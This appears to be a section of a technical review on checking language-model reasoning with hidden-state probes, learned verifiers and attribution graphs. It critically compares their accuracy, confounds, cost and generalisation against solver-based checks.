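Some of the signal is present before the model writes the answer. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through an attempt and 79% at the end. These accuracies are hard to interpret because always predicting that the model's answer is right would score about 77%. But AUROC also rose closer to the answer.

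The signal was much weaker in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary model that writes short chains of thought. Zhang, Chen and colleagues suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens the signal. Part of the difference may be due to the ordinary model providing less data, since it gave one answer per problem while the reasoning model gave about six.

To measure how many tokens a probe could save, the researchers went through finished traces and accepted the first intermediate answer whose probe score exceeded a threshold. Without early stopping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 88.6% of the MATH problems.

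| Rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 88.6% | None |
| Stop above 0.9 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Stop above 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

The loss at the lower threshold is about two problems out of 500. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was clearly worse. It got 82.5% right, compared with 87.4% for the probe at a threshold of 0.8, which used about as many tokens.

So for this model, about a fifth of the text came after an answer that the probe could already have accepted. The saving might be smaller in live use, because someone would have to choose the threshold before seeing the test results, and a program would have to recognize the end of an attempt without seeing what follows. The probe stops traces that already look right, so most of the saving comes from cutting redundant checking. Unlike the step checks in the previous section, it doesn't shorten a trace that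 is going wrong.

### Ranking finished traces by their steps

A probe on one hidden state uses information from only one point in a trace. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) uses the whole sequence of steps to choose the best of several finished traces. Its hidden-state reward model takes one vector from the end of each step, at a line break or a similar boundary. A linear layer reduces each vector to 256 numbers, and a small transformer, the same kind of network as a language model, relates the steps to each other. The model then averages the results and turns them into a single score. The whole network has about 2 million parameters.

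To train it, Li and Zhu sampled 64 traces per problem and labelled each by its final answer. The network learns from pairs of traces for the same problem, one right and one wrong, with this loss:

**loss = log(1 + e^−(score of right trace − score of wrong trace))**

The loss is 0.31 if the right trace scores 2 and the wrong one 1, and 1.31 if the scores are reversed. With the four traces of the hall problem, the network would learn to score the sound trace and trace C above traces A and B. It would not learn to rank the sound trace against trace C, because both end in 180.

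Comparing traces within a problem suits best-of-N, where the verifier never has to compare an easy problem with a hard one. With this loss, problems whose traces are all right or all wrong contribute nothing to training. On GSM8K with Qwen3-1.7B, a verifier trained this way reached 85.9% accuracy when choosing among eight traces, compared with 83.9% for a network trained to classify each trace separately.

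The method matched or beat a 55-million-parameter text-reading verifier in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. On GSM8K, it nearly matched Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model with about 7 billion parameters. The reward model still did better on harder problems, especially AIME.

Much simpler scores also came close to HSRM's accuracy. Li and Zhu ranked traces by total probability, entropy or length, and compared HSRM with whichever did best in each of the 16 combinations. HSRM's accuracy was higher in 12, equal in two and lower in two, with differences from −1.6 to +2.4 points. This comparison favours the simple scores, because nobody would know in advance which one to use, but it also shows that the network's practical advantage is small.

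Most of that advantage remains when the network receives only the last hidden state. On GSM8K with Qwen3-1.7B, the AUROC within a problem was 0.69 with that state alone and 0.71 with one hidden state for each step. A network of similar size that read the text reached only 0.52, but it had to learn language from scratch, so its low score doesn't show that the text lacks information about correctness.

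### What the small network saves

Li and Zhu estimate that HSRM needs about five orders of magnitude less computation per candidate than the 7-billion-parameter model. This is plausible because HSRM has about 3,500 times fewer parameters and, if a step averages 30 tokens, processes 30 times fewer vectors. Multiplying these factors gives a ratio of about 100,000.

The total computation for best-of-N falls by much less, because the model still has to write all the traces. If computation per token is proportional to the number of parameters, the reward model accounts for about 80% of the total when a 1.7-billion-parameter model writes the traces, and about a third when a 14-billion-parameter model does. HSRM removes nearly all of that share.

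Reading correctness from activations also requires labels for the model being checked. For GSM8K, Li and Zhu used 500 problems, or 32,000 labelled traces. Accuracy was 83.4% with 25 problems, compared with 86.2% with all 500.

### Reading after the deliberation

The experiments above used Qwen3 in a mode where it writes a short solution. In its thinking mode, Qwen3 first reasons at length and then writes a cleaner answer, which usually repeats the main steps. Li and Zhu tested on MATH-500 whether HSRM should read the whole output or only the answer that follows the reasoning.

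| Model | AUROC, full trace | AUROC, only after deliberation | Accuracy of the chosen trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.669 | 0.736 | 82.0% → 83.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.672 | 0.884 | 86.3% → 87.0% |

A likely reason is that the model's reasoning includes wrong ideas that it later drops. A hidden state from partway through the reasoning may therefore reflect an error that doesn't affect the final answer.

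Qwen3-4B's accuracy barely improved, even though the ranking became far better. This AUROC covers only problems where some of the eight traces are right and some are wrong. When a model usually gets all eight right or all eight wrong, a better ranking rarely changes the result.

The signal was therefore clearest after the model had written nearly all the tokens that an early verdict could have saved. A verdict that late can still help choose among finished traces, but it can't shorten a long deliberation.

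### Scoring each step as the model writes it

*ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) scores every reasoning step for correctness. Its probe reads the hidden states of all layers at each token of the step, relates them to each other with a small transformer, and averages the result into one score. A second version reads the scores of the most likely next tokens and the attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each preceding token. Both versions have fewer than 10 million parameters.

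Reading a step's correctness from activations requires labels for steps, not just for final answers. Ni and colleagues collected about 32,000 traces for 10,800 problems and had a language model judge each step. The judge was either DeepSeek-R1 or the same model that wrote the trace. They call the second option self-supervised, but that judge was also given the correct answer, so the labels still depend on problems with known answers. The paper gives the cost of the labels as $200 in one passage and as more than $2,000 with DeepSeek-R1 in another. Training took only four GPU-hours.

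They measured error detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flagged steps that are wrong as the threshold varies. Random guessing scores the share of wrong steps in the data, rather than the 0.5 it scores on AUROC, so these figures aren't comparable with AUROC. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off.

| Scorer | Mathematics | Planning and general knowledge |
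|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Best score without training, such as token probability | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Best process reward model | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| ReProbe on hidden states, with the model's own labels | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The trained probe did far better than raw confidence and about as well as the best reward models, which are more than 700 times larger. DeepSeek-R1 also supplied the labels for this test, and it agreed with human labels on about 95% of steps in PRM800K and about 90% elsewhere, so small differences in the table mean little.

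The probe and the reward models seem to catch partly different errors. On MATH, one of the reward models scored 0.59 alone and 0.61 when combined with the probe.

Better detection improved answer accuracy modestly. Over eight datasets, a single trace from Qwen3-8B was right 59.8% of the time. Choosing among five or ten traces with the best reward models raised this to 61.5%, and choosing with the four versions of ReProbe raised it to between 61.9% and 62.8%. Picking a correct trace whenever there was one would have reached 72.1%, so all these methods missed most of the possible gain.

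Step scores can also guide the model as it writes. In beam search, the model keeps five partial traces, writes five possible next steps for each, and continues with the five highest-scoring of the 25. Beam search with the best version of ReProbe averaged 76.6% over seven datasets, compared with 71.6% with the best reward model. But the weakest of ReProbe's four versions averaged 70.0%, and their designs don't indicate in advance which will do best.

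ReProbe's advantage was less consistent in thinking mode. When Qwen3-32B wrote the reasoning, the best reward model was clearly better than ReProbe at finding errors in mathematics (0.75 against 0.63) and slightly worse outside mathematics. When choosing among ten traces by Qwen3-1.7B, ReProbe reached 60.6%, much better than the 52.8% for a single trace. Ranking the traces by token probability also gave 60.6%, without any labels or training.

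Ni and colleagues report that the probe ran 2.6 to 25 times faster than the reward models. This speedup is far smaller than HSRM's factor of 100,000, partly because it compares measured running times rather than operation counts, and partly because ReProbe reads every token and every layer. The probe works only for the model whose hidden states it was trained on, whereas a reward model that reads text can judge any model's traces.

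### Tracing the computation behind a step

A probe can indicate that a step is probably wrong, but not what went wrong inside the network. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) try to find out by examining how the parts of the network influenced each other. They tested their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

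1. In each layer, they replace the feed-forward block, a large part of the network that is hard to interpret, with a **transcoder**. This is a network trained to give nearly the same output, but it works through 131,072 features, of which only 128 are active at a time. People can often work out what a single feature represents, such as multiplication.
2. For each reasoning step, they build an **attribution graph**. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the likely next tokens, and its connections show how strongly one node influenced another.
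3. They remove the weakest nodes and connections and summarize the rest in numbers. These include how many features are active, how strongly, in which layers, and how densely the graph is connected. The summary also includes the probability and entropy of the next token.
4. A classifier based on decision trees predicts from these numbers whether the step is right.

The tests used expressions with "true" and "false", arithmetic expressions, and GSM8K. For the first two tasks, a step got a label only if a program and a larger language model agreed on it. For GSM8K, the labels came from the language model alone. Zhao and colleagues discarded everything after the first wrong step.

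| Task | Steps that were wrong | AUROC of CRV | Best other method | Correct steps flagged when CRV catches 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false expressions | 0.2% | 0.76 | 0.59 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.92 | 0.76 | 37% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 80% |

The graphs clearly contain information about errors, but CRV raises too many false alarms to be a usable error detector. In 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 would be wrong. To catch 114 of them, CRV would also flag about 3,660 correct steps, so only 3% of its flags would be real errors. A higher threshold would raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors.

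The comparison with ordinary probes may also be too favourable. Zhao and colleagues trained a linear probe and a slightly larger one on the average hidden state of each step, and both scored only 0.53 to 0.56, close to guessing. For two of the three tasks, the best layer was the first, which represents the words before the network has done any reasoning with them. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan got much better results from probes on simple addition, so a different way of reading the hidden states might have narrowed the gap. Zhao and colleagues also didn't use a reasoning model, and the signal that Zhang, Chen and colleagues found was weak in a non-reasoning model.

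The arithmetic score fell most, from 0.92 to 0.88, when Zhao and colleagues left the numbers that describe single nodes out of the summary. It fell only to 0.91 when they left out the numbers that describe the shape of the graph. The strength of particular features therefore seems to matter more than how they connect.

CRV normally builds its graph at the last token of a step. When it used the last token before the step instead, it scored 0.86 on arithmetic, 0.69 on the true/false task, and an unchanged 0.70 on GSM8K. Much of the signal is therefore available before the model writes the step, although part of it may only reflect that some steps are harder than others.

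### Changing a single feature

The advantage of this approach is that a researcher can trace a flag to particular features and change them. In one example, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied the sum by 7 before adding the other 7, and got 105. CRV flagged this step, and in the graph, a last-layer feature associated with multiplication was unusually active. When Zhao and colleagues set this feature to zero and let the model write the step again, it added 7 to 14, multiplied the result by 7, and got the correct answer, 147.

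In another example, the model had to evaluate −(5 + 4 × 9) and wrote −1 − 41 = −42. This time, the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature, and the model multiplied −1 by 41 and got −41.

These two cases show that the features influenced what the model wrote. They are weaker evidence that CRV has found the causes of errors in general, since turning off a multiplication feature might prevent a multiplication whether or not it was a mistake. Zhao and colleagues describe the first repair as a proof of concept. A larger test would count how often such changes repair wrong steps and how often they spoil correct ones.

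Training CRV's transcoders took 32 Nvidia H200 GPUs and a dataset of 10 billion tokens, and every reasoning step needs its own graph. Zhao and colleagues say CRV uses orders of magnitude more resources than methods that read probabilities or hidden states, and they offer it as a research instrument, not a practical verifier.

### Signals, labels and costs

| Method | Signal | Training label | Moment of the verdict | Cost of checking |
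|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConf (Fu and colleagues) | Probabilities of the likeliest next tokens | None, but 16 full traces per problem to set the threshold | During the trace, over the latest 2,048 tokens | Almost nothing per token, but useful only with many traces |
| Probe on answers (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) | One last-layer hidden state | Whether the intermediate answer is right | After each intermediate answer | One very small classifier per answer |
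| HSRM (Li and Zhu) | Last-layer hidden states at the ends of steps | Whether the final answer is right | After the whole trace | A network of about 2 million parameters, once per trace |
| ReProbe (Ni and colleagues) | Hidden states of all layers, at every token | Whether the step is right, as judged by a language model | After each step | A network of under 10 million parameters, once per step |
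| CRV (Zhao and colleagues) | Influences between features inside the network | Whether the step is right, as judged by a language model and, for two tasks, a program | After each step, or before it with less accuracy on two of three tasks | Replacement layers for the whole model and a graph for every step |

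## Whether internal signals can replace a check

A probe on a model's hidden states can check a reasoning step without anyone translating it into formal language, as a solver requires, and without waiting for the model's final answer. If the probe were accurate enough, it could replace the other two checks.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the most encouraging results. Its linear probes were trained to predict wrong answers from the hidden state at the end of a trace. For Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, the probe's AUROC on competition problems was 0.95, compared with 0.82 for comparing five sampled answers and 0.67 for asking the model to rate its own confidence. The model rated its wrong answers 4.55 out of 5 on average, almost as high as its right ones (4.87). A probe that used only the hidden state after the first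 step still reached 0.79.

The case for replacing the other checks with such a probe rests on six claims:

1. The signal concerns this trace, and not just the difficulty of the problem.
2. It comes early enough to save much of the trace.
3. It measures whether the steps are valid.
4. It carries over to new tasks and new models.
5. It costs less in total.
6. Acting on it leads to better answers.

Replacing a solver requires all six. A final-answer check doesn't test the steps, so a probe could replace that check without measuring validity.

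### Detecting mistakes or recognizing hard problems

Models fail more often on hard problems, so a probe can predict failures well just by recognizing hard problems. Suppose a model solves half the problems in a set 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A score that records only which half a problem is in has an AUROC of 0.90 over all traces. But two traces for the same problem always get the same score, so the AUROC within a problem is 0.5.

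Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the usual AUROC into two parts:

**pooled AUROC = λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC**

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both traces answer the same problem. In a test with one trace per problem, λ is zero, so the result doesn't measure how well the score compares two attempts at one problem. Sampling a few more traces per problem barely raises λ. With 100 problems from the example above and five traces for each, it is only about 0.3%.

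The effect is also large in real data. On 192,000 traces by DeepSeek-R1, a score that reflected the problem's difficulty and ignored the trace reached an AUROC of 0.873, which Bulut notes is within the range published for probes.

The main test by Yuan and colleagues used one trace per problem, so differences in problem difficulty could explain much of the 0.95. They addressed this with a second test in which each model attempted 50 problems five times. The table covers the problems where a model produced both right and wrong traces. The effect size d is the difference between the mean scores divided by their standard deviation.

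| Model | Effect size d | Mean error score, right → wrong traces | Problems with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.36 → 0.56 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.15 → 0.39 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.55 | 0.28 → 0.48 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.13 | 0.45 → 0.50 | 18 |

Wrong traces got higher error scores in all four models, so the probes detect something about the individual trace. The effect is much smaller than one would expect from the 0.95, though. If the scores of right and wrong traces followed normal distributions with equal spread, these values of d would correspond to AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.69, with 0.65 for Qwen2.5-3B. The paper's text gives a range of 0.55 to 0.83 for d, which doesn't match its table. For a fifth model, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, d was −0.30, meaning that right traces got higher error scores than wrong ones. That result covers only 14 problems,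 so it could easily be chance.

Unfinished traces may also have raised the 0.95 result. The models could write at most 512 tokens per chain of thought, and a trace that stops before the answer presumably counts as wrong. A probe on the last token could detect such a trace without judging its reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B solved only 33% of the problems, while the 3-billion-parameter model solved 53%, which suggests that many of the larger model's "wrong" traces had this kind of problem.

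*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) controls for difficulty more carefully. It studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The model answered synthetic logic questions, and a probe read its hidden states over the first 48 tokens of answers that hadn't stated a conclusion by then.

On a set of 1,164 questions, adding the hidden states to the model's token probabilities raised the AUROC by 0.153. When the baseline also included simple facts about the question, such as its length and the number of deduction steps, the gain fell to 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. This second comparison puts the probe at a slight disadvantage, because one of those facts was which option is correct, which nobody would know for a new question.

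Kirin then compared right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe ranked the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for token probabilities and the facts about the question, so question difficulty doesn't fully explain the probe's performance. But the probe ranked only 53% of 253 pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57% of 102 pairs for a sibling model, and both results are compatible with chance.

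A probe that measures difficulty may be good enough for deciding how much effort to spend on a problem, because hard problems need more checking. But a predictor given only the question could do the same job before the model writes anything.

### How early the signal comes

The AUROC of 0.79 after the first step is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.634 to 0.840, and Yuan and colleagues give its sample size as 89 in one table and 200 in another. They also say that the first step gives 98% of the performance of the full trace, but that figure compares 0.787 with 0.800, the full-trace result in a test of 89 traces. The figure would be 83% if they used their main full-trace result of 0.953.

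They didn't repeat the within-problem comparison for the first step, so difficulty could still explain the result there. Bulut reconstructed a published experiment on early prediction as closely as possible and found an AUROC of 0.849 after only four tokens. Within problems, the AUROC was 0.496, and it was also indistinguishable from chance at the nine other points he tested. Four tokens contain very little reasoning, so it makes sense that the 0.849 mostly reflected the question.

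Bulut also tested two small open models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, using an analysis fixed in advance. Facts about the question predicted success with an AUROC of 0.83, and adding internal signals from the first 512 tokens gave 0.85. The interval for the difference, −0.05 to +0.17, is too wide to rule out a useful gain.

Another argument for an early hidden signal comes from a classifier that Yuan and colleagues trained on the words of the first step. It reached only 0.59, about 0.20 less than the probe, and they conclude that the model conceals what it knows about its errors. But the hidden state after the first step also depends on the question, which the text classifier apparently didn't receive, so the difference could come from the question as well as from concealed knowledge.

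Kirin gave a simple word-frequency classifier the question and the first 48 tokens, and the classifier ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly, about the same as the probe. In 78% of all pairs from that set, the conclusion came later in the right answer than in the wrong one, and the probe did well only on those pairs. So the probe may mostly detect that the model is reaching a conclusion early, which also shows in the text.

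The signal is clearer late in the trace. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) reports that the hidden-state changes in a reasoning model's right and wrong runs differ most near the end. Similarly, Li and Zhu's network ranked traces best when it read only the answer after the deliberation.

A weak early signal could still save tokens when the model writes several answers at once, because the program only has to decide which ones to continue. Kirin simulated this by starting six answers to each of 180 hard logic questions, keeping the best two after 80 tokens, and choosing between them at the end. This solved 45.6% of the questions, compared with 40.6% when three answers were finished and one was chosen. But the difference could be due to chance, and starting six answers used slightly more tokens per question (868 instead of 814).

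### Right answers and valid steps

Most probes are trained on labels based on final answers, which mark trace C of the hall problem as right. Such a probe predicts the result of a final-answer check. Training it still requires waiting for the final answer of every trace in the training data, but using it does not require that wait.

One reply is that a wrong answer nearly always comes from a wrong step, so the probe's score might drop where the mistake happens. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested this on hard mathematics problems with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 in thinking mode. They sampled continuations from many points in each wrong trace, usually eight per point, and called a trace unrecoverable once the success rate stayed at or below 10% from there on. This gave three kinds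 of failure:

- The model had almost no chance from the start.
- The trace was recoverable until a particular step ruined it, such as a sign error that every later line builds on.
- The trace was still recoverable at every point they tested, but ended in a wrong answer.

A probe trained on final answers had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model goes back over its work, reached 0.77 to 0.78. But for the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe wrongly rated 81% of the traces ruined by one step as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of the traces that stayed recoverable. So the probe did worse on the traces where finding a particular step would help most.

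Subhnil and colleagues also trained probes to find the step that ruined the trace. Such steps tend to come late, so they compared the probes with a rule that predicts a late step from the length of the trace alone. For the smaller model, a probe trained specifically for this task did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. An average of five probes beat it, but in only one of two training setups. For the larger model, a different probe did worse than the rule in all five runs.

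This doesn't quite test whether a step is valid. A false equation that the model usually notices and repairs wouldn't count, because it doesn't ruin the trace. Whether a step ruins the trace depends on what happens later, which a probe that reads only the earlier text can't access. The results also cover only two layers of each model.

Training a probe on labels for single steps brings it closer to measuring validity. The step scores of Ni and colleagues came close to the best process reward models at finding wrong steps in mathematics, so the hidden states contain useful information about individual steps. But a language model supplied the labels for their probe. If that labeling model often misses an omitted case, the probe will probably learn to miss it too. A high score therefore predicts that the labeling model would accept the step. When Z3 shows that a correctly translated step follows,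 the result doesn't depend on labels.

### New tasks and new models

An arithmetic checker works the same way on a physics problem as on a school exercise, but a probe may not, because it learns whatever separates right from wrong in its training data. The table compares AUROCs for probes trained on one task and tested on another with AUROCs for probes trained on the test task itself. ARC is a set of commonsense questions. The last four rows use Zhao and colleagues' attribution graphs and are for single reasoning steps.

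| Method | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | When trained on the test task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, 3B | Competition mathematics | ARC | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Yuan and colleagues, 7B | Competition mathematics | ARC | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Arithmetic | GSM8K | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Zhao and colleagues | True/false expressions | GSM8K | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Zhao and colleagues | GSM8K | Arithmetic | 0.55 | 0.92 |
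| Zhao and colleagues | GSM8K | True/false expressions | 0.46 | 0.76 |

Most of these probes ranked steps about as well as chance on a new task, and two did slightly worse. But when Zhao and colleagues trained one classifier on all three of their tasks, it reached 0.71 on GSM8K and 0.91 on arithmetic. So a single classifier can learn several kinds of error if the training data includes them.

Ni and colleagues had much better results with a probe trained only on mathematics. On tasks that involved planning trips, meetings and calendars, the area under its precision–recall curve was between 0.79 and 0.82, compared with 0.49 to 0.59 for guessing. On a set of science questions it scored 0.55, compared with 0.13 for guessing. The best reward model scored 0.71 to 0.76 on the planning tasks and 0.43 on the science questions.

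Li and Zhu also found good transfer between sets of mathematics problems. After training on GSM8K, their network chose better solutions to olympiad problems than a text-reading verifier with 55 million parameters. Their network and Ni and colleagues' network each learned from about 30,000 traces, while Yuan and colleagues used 100. The amount of data may explain part of the difference, although the methods differ in several other ways.

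Moving a probe to a new model is harder, because the same entry of the hidden state can mean something different in the new model. Closely related models are an exception. Kirin trained probes on Ouro-RLTT to rank finished answers by quality, and they worked almost as well on two sibling models as probes trained on those models. But when he used them to predict which of a model's own answers were right, their AUROC in a small test was 0.35 to 0.48, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. For unrelated models, researchers train a new probe for each one, as Li and Zhu did for their Qwen and Llama models.

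### What a cheap probe costs

A probe adds almost no computation to each trace, but generating its training data can take a lot. For GSM8K, Li and Zhu had each model write 32,000 traces. A 7-billion-parameter reward model needs about four times as much computation to read a trace as a 1.7-billion-parameter model needs to write it. Writing the smaller model's training traces therefore takes as much computation as running the reward model on about 7,800 traces, or 970 problems with best-of-8. Beyond that point, the probe uses less computation overall. When a 14-billion-parameter model writes the traces, reaching that point takes about 8,000 problems.

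Training a detector on a model's internal signals would be worthwhile for a company that answers millions of similar questions, but not for someone who wants to check a few hundred. Anyone who replaces the model usually has to collect new traces, label them and train the detector again.

The labels also require known answers, and comparing a model's answers with them takes some work. Li and Zhu had a language model settle cases that a program couldn't, which changed about 3% of their labels. A probe is therefore easiest to train on tasks where a final-answer check already works. It can still be useful for those tasks, because one can train it on old problems with known answers and then use it on new ones. For questions where even the old answers are in dispute, a judge would have to supply the labels.

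The company behind a closed model could run the probe and return a score with each answer, but outside users would have to trust the score and the company's tests of it. They can rerun the check on an equation or a Lean proof themselves.

### Acting on the signal

Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using their probe to get better answers:

- **Steering** changes the hidden states during generation. It subtracts α times the part of each hidden state that lies along the probe's error direction. With α = 1 this removes that part, and with α = 8 it reverses it and makes it seven times as large.
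- **Best-of-N** keeps the trace with the lowest error score.
- **Self-correction** asks the model to review its solution.
- **Patching** inserts hidden states from a right trace into a new attempt at the same problem. One version instead subtracts the error direction.

The table shows the percentage of right answers without and with each method.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
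| Steering, α = 5 | 53 → 56 | 60 → 60 |
| Steering, α = 8 | 53 → 47 | 60 → 64 |
| Best of 12, compared with a random choice | 56 → 62 | 72 → 70 |
| Review of every answer | 60 → 57 | 70 → 67 |
| Review of wrong answers only | 60 → 61 | 70 → 71 |
| Patching, half from the right trace | 65 → 0 | 33 → 7 |
| Subtracting the error direction | 65 → 65 | 33 → 47 |

Yuan and colleagues say that all four methods fail and that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". Their table is less clear-cut, since the 7-billion-parameter model gained 4 points with one setting and 14 with another. These gains may well be noise. The percentages for patching would fit a test with 15 problems, where a 14-point gain would be just two problems.

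The probe could still be useful as a check even if steering never works. Yuan and colleagues compare it to a thermometer, which can't cure a fever but is still useful for deciding who needs a doctor. Solvers also check reasoning without changing the model's hidden states.

The self-correction results are also weak evidence about the probe. Asking the model to review only its wrong answers gained just one point, even though selecting those answers requires perfect detection. The prompt included an instruction to look for errors but not their location. The equation checker of Elimelech and colleagues, which identifies the false line and gives the values of both sides, raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy by 5.6 points. The models and problems were different, but a location and a reason are probably more useful than a general warning. A score for the whole trace doesn't include a location or a reason.

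The probe's failure in best-of-N matters more, because there it is used only to judge traces. With 12 traces per problem, a majority vote got 75% of problems right for both models, while the probe's choice was right for 62% and 70%. At least one of the 12 traces was right for 88% and 91% of the problems, so a better way of choosing could have scored much higher.

Li and Zhu had more success in choosing among traces, and the training offers a likely explanation. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, one that depends on the problem and one that depends on the trace:

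**score = difficulty part + trace part**

Yuan and colleagues trained their probe on one trace for each of 100 problems, so it could lower its training error by learning only the difficulty part. That part is the same for all 12 traces of a problem, so it can't help choose among them. Li and Zhu trained on 64 traces per problem, with a loss that uses only the difference between the scores of a right and a wrong trace. The difficulty part cancels in that difference, so the network has to learn the trace part.

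Li and Zhu also trained a network without this loss, to classify each trace separately. Its AUROC within problems was 0.687 on GSM8K and 0.587 on MATH-500, compared with 0.718 and 0.620 for the network trained with it. Both networks still did better than guessing, so having many traces per problem may matter more than the loss. Training the linear probe of Yuan and colleagues on data with many traces per problem could test this.

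The advantage of training this way shouldn't be overstated. Li and Zhu don't list a majority vote among their baselines, although it beat the probe in the other study. Giving their network 64 traces to choose from instead of 8 added only 0 to 1.2 points. In Kirin's experiment, a probe picked a correct answer for 27 of 32 questions, but a selector that used only features such as length did so for 24.

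Kirin reports a clearer result when the model could decline to answer. When the model answered only the 70% of questions with the highest confidence scores, 92.6% of its answers were right if the scores came from the probe and simple text features together, compared with 88.4% if they came from the text features alone. That probe read nearly the whole answer, which often already stated the conclusion. The early probe added no measurable benefit once several finished answers were available to compare.

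Kirin also tried seven ways of steering the model, and none consistently improved its answers. The two successful repairs by Zhao and colleagues were much more specific, because each changed a feature related to multiplication at a step known to be wrong. A probe's error direction combines everything that predicts failure, including difficulty, so steering along it has no such specific effect.

### Using a probe to decide what to check

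A probe that can't replace a solver can still be used to choose which traces the solver checks. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) describes a similar method, which uses a probe's score to determine when a model should get help from a teacher.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 traces are wrong, and the probe flags 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. It then flags 80 wrong traces and 180 right ones, or 26% of all traces, so only 31% of the flags are correct. This share depends on how often the model fails. If half of the traces were wrong, 80% of the flags would be correct, and if only 1% were wrong, about 4% would be.

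Suppose a solver can give a verdict on 40% of traces and its verdicts are always right. If we send it all 1,000 traces, it finds 40 of the 100 wrong ones. If we send it only the 260 flagged ones, it finds 32. We miss a fifth of the errors it would have found but avoid 74% of the solver runs. Sending 260 traces chosen at random would find only about 10 errors.

How we handle the other flagged traces matters just as much. The solver returns no verdict on 156 of them, which we can either accept or reject.

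| Policy | Solver runs | Wrong traces accepted | Right traces rejected | Wrong share of accepted traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 10.0% |
| Reject every flagged trace | 0 | 20 | 180 | 2.7% |
| Send all to the solver, reject refuted ones | 1,000 | 60 | 0 | 6.3% |
| Send flagged ones, reject refuted ones | 260 | 68 | 0 | 7.0% |
| Send flagged ones, accept only confirmed ones | 260 | 20 | 108 | 2.5% |

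If accepting a wrong trace is harmful, the last policy is attractive. It accepts as few wrong traces as rejecting every flagged trace does, and the solver lets it keep 72 right traces that the probe alone would have rejected. If losing right traces is worse, we can accept the undecided ones, but then 68 wrong traces get through.

These numbers assume that the solver is equally likely to reach a verdict on flagged and unflagged errors, which may not be true. If the probe flags every error that the solver can decide, the combination finds all 40. If the probe mostly flags errors that are hard to translate, such as a misread question, the combination could find as few as 20. Before relying on this arrangement, someone should run the solver on a large set of traces with known errors and count how many of the errors it finds are also flagged.

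The overlap can change when the problems or the model change, so it also makes sense to keep sending some unflagged traces to the solver. In this example, finding errors this way would take many checks, because only 8 of the 740 unflagged traces contain an error that the solver could find. Checking a random tenth of them would reveal fewer than one error on average.
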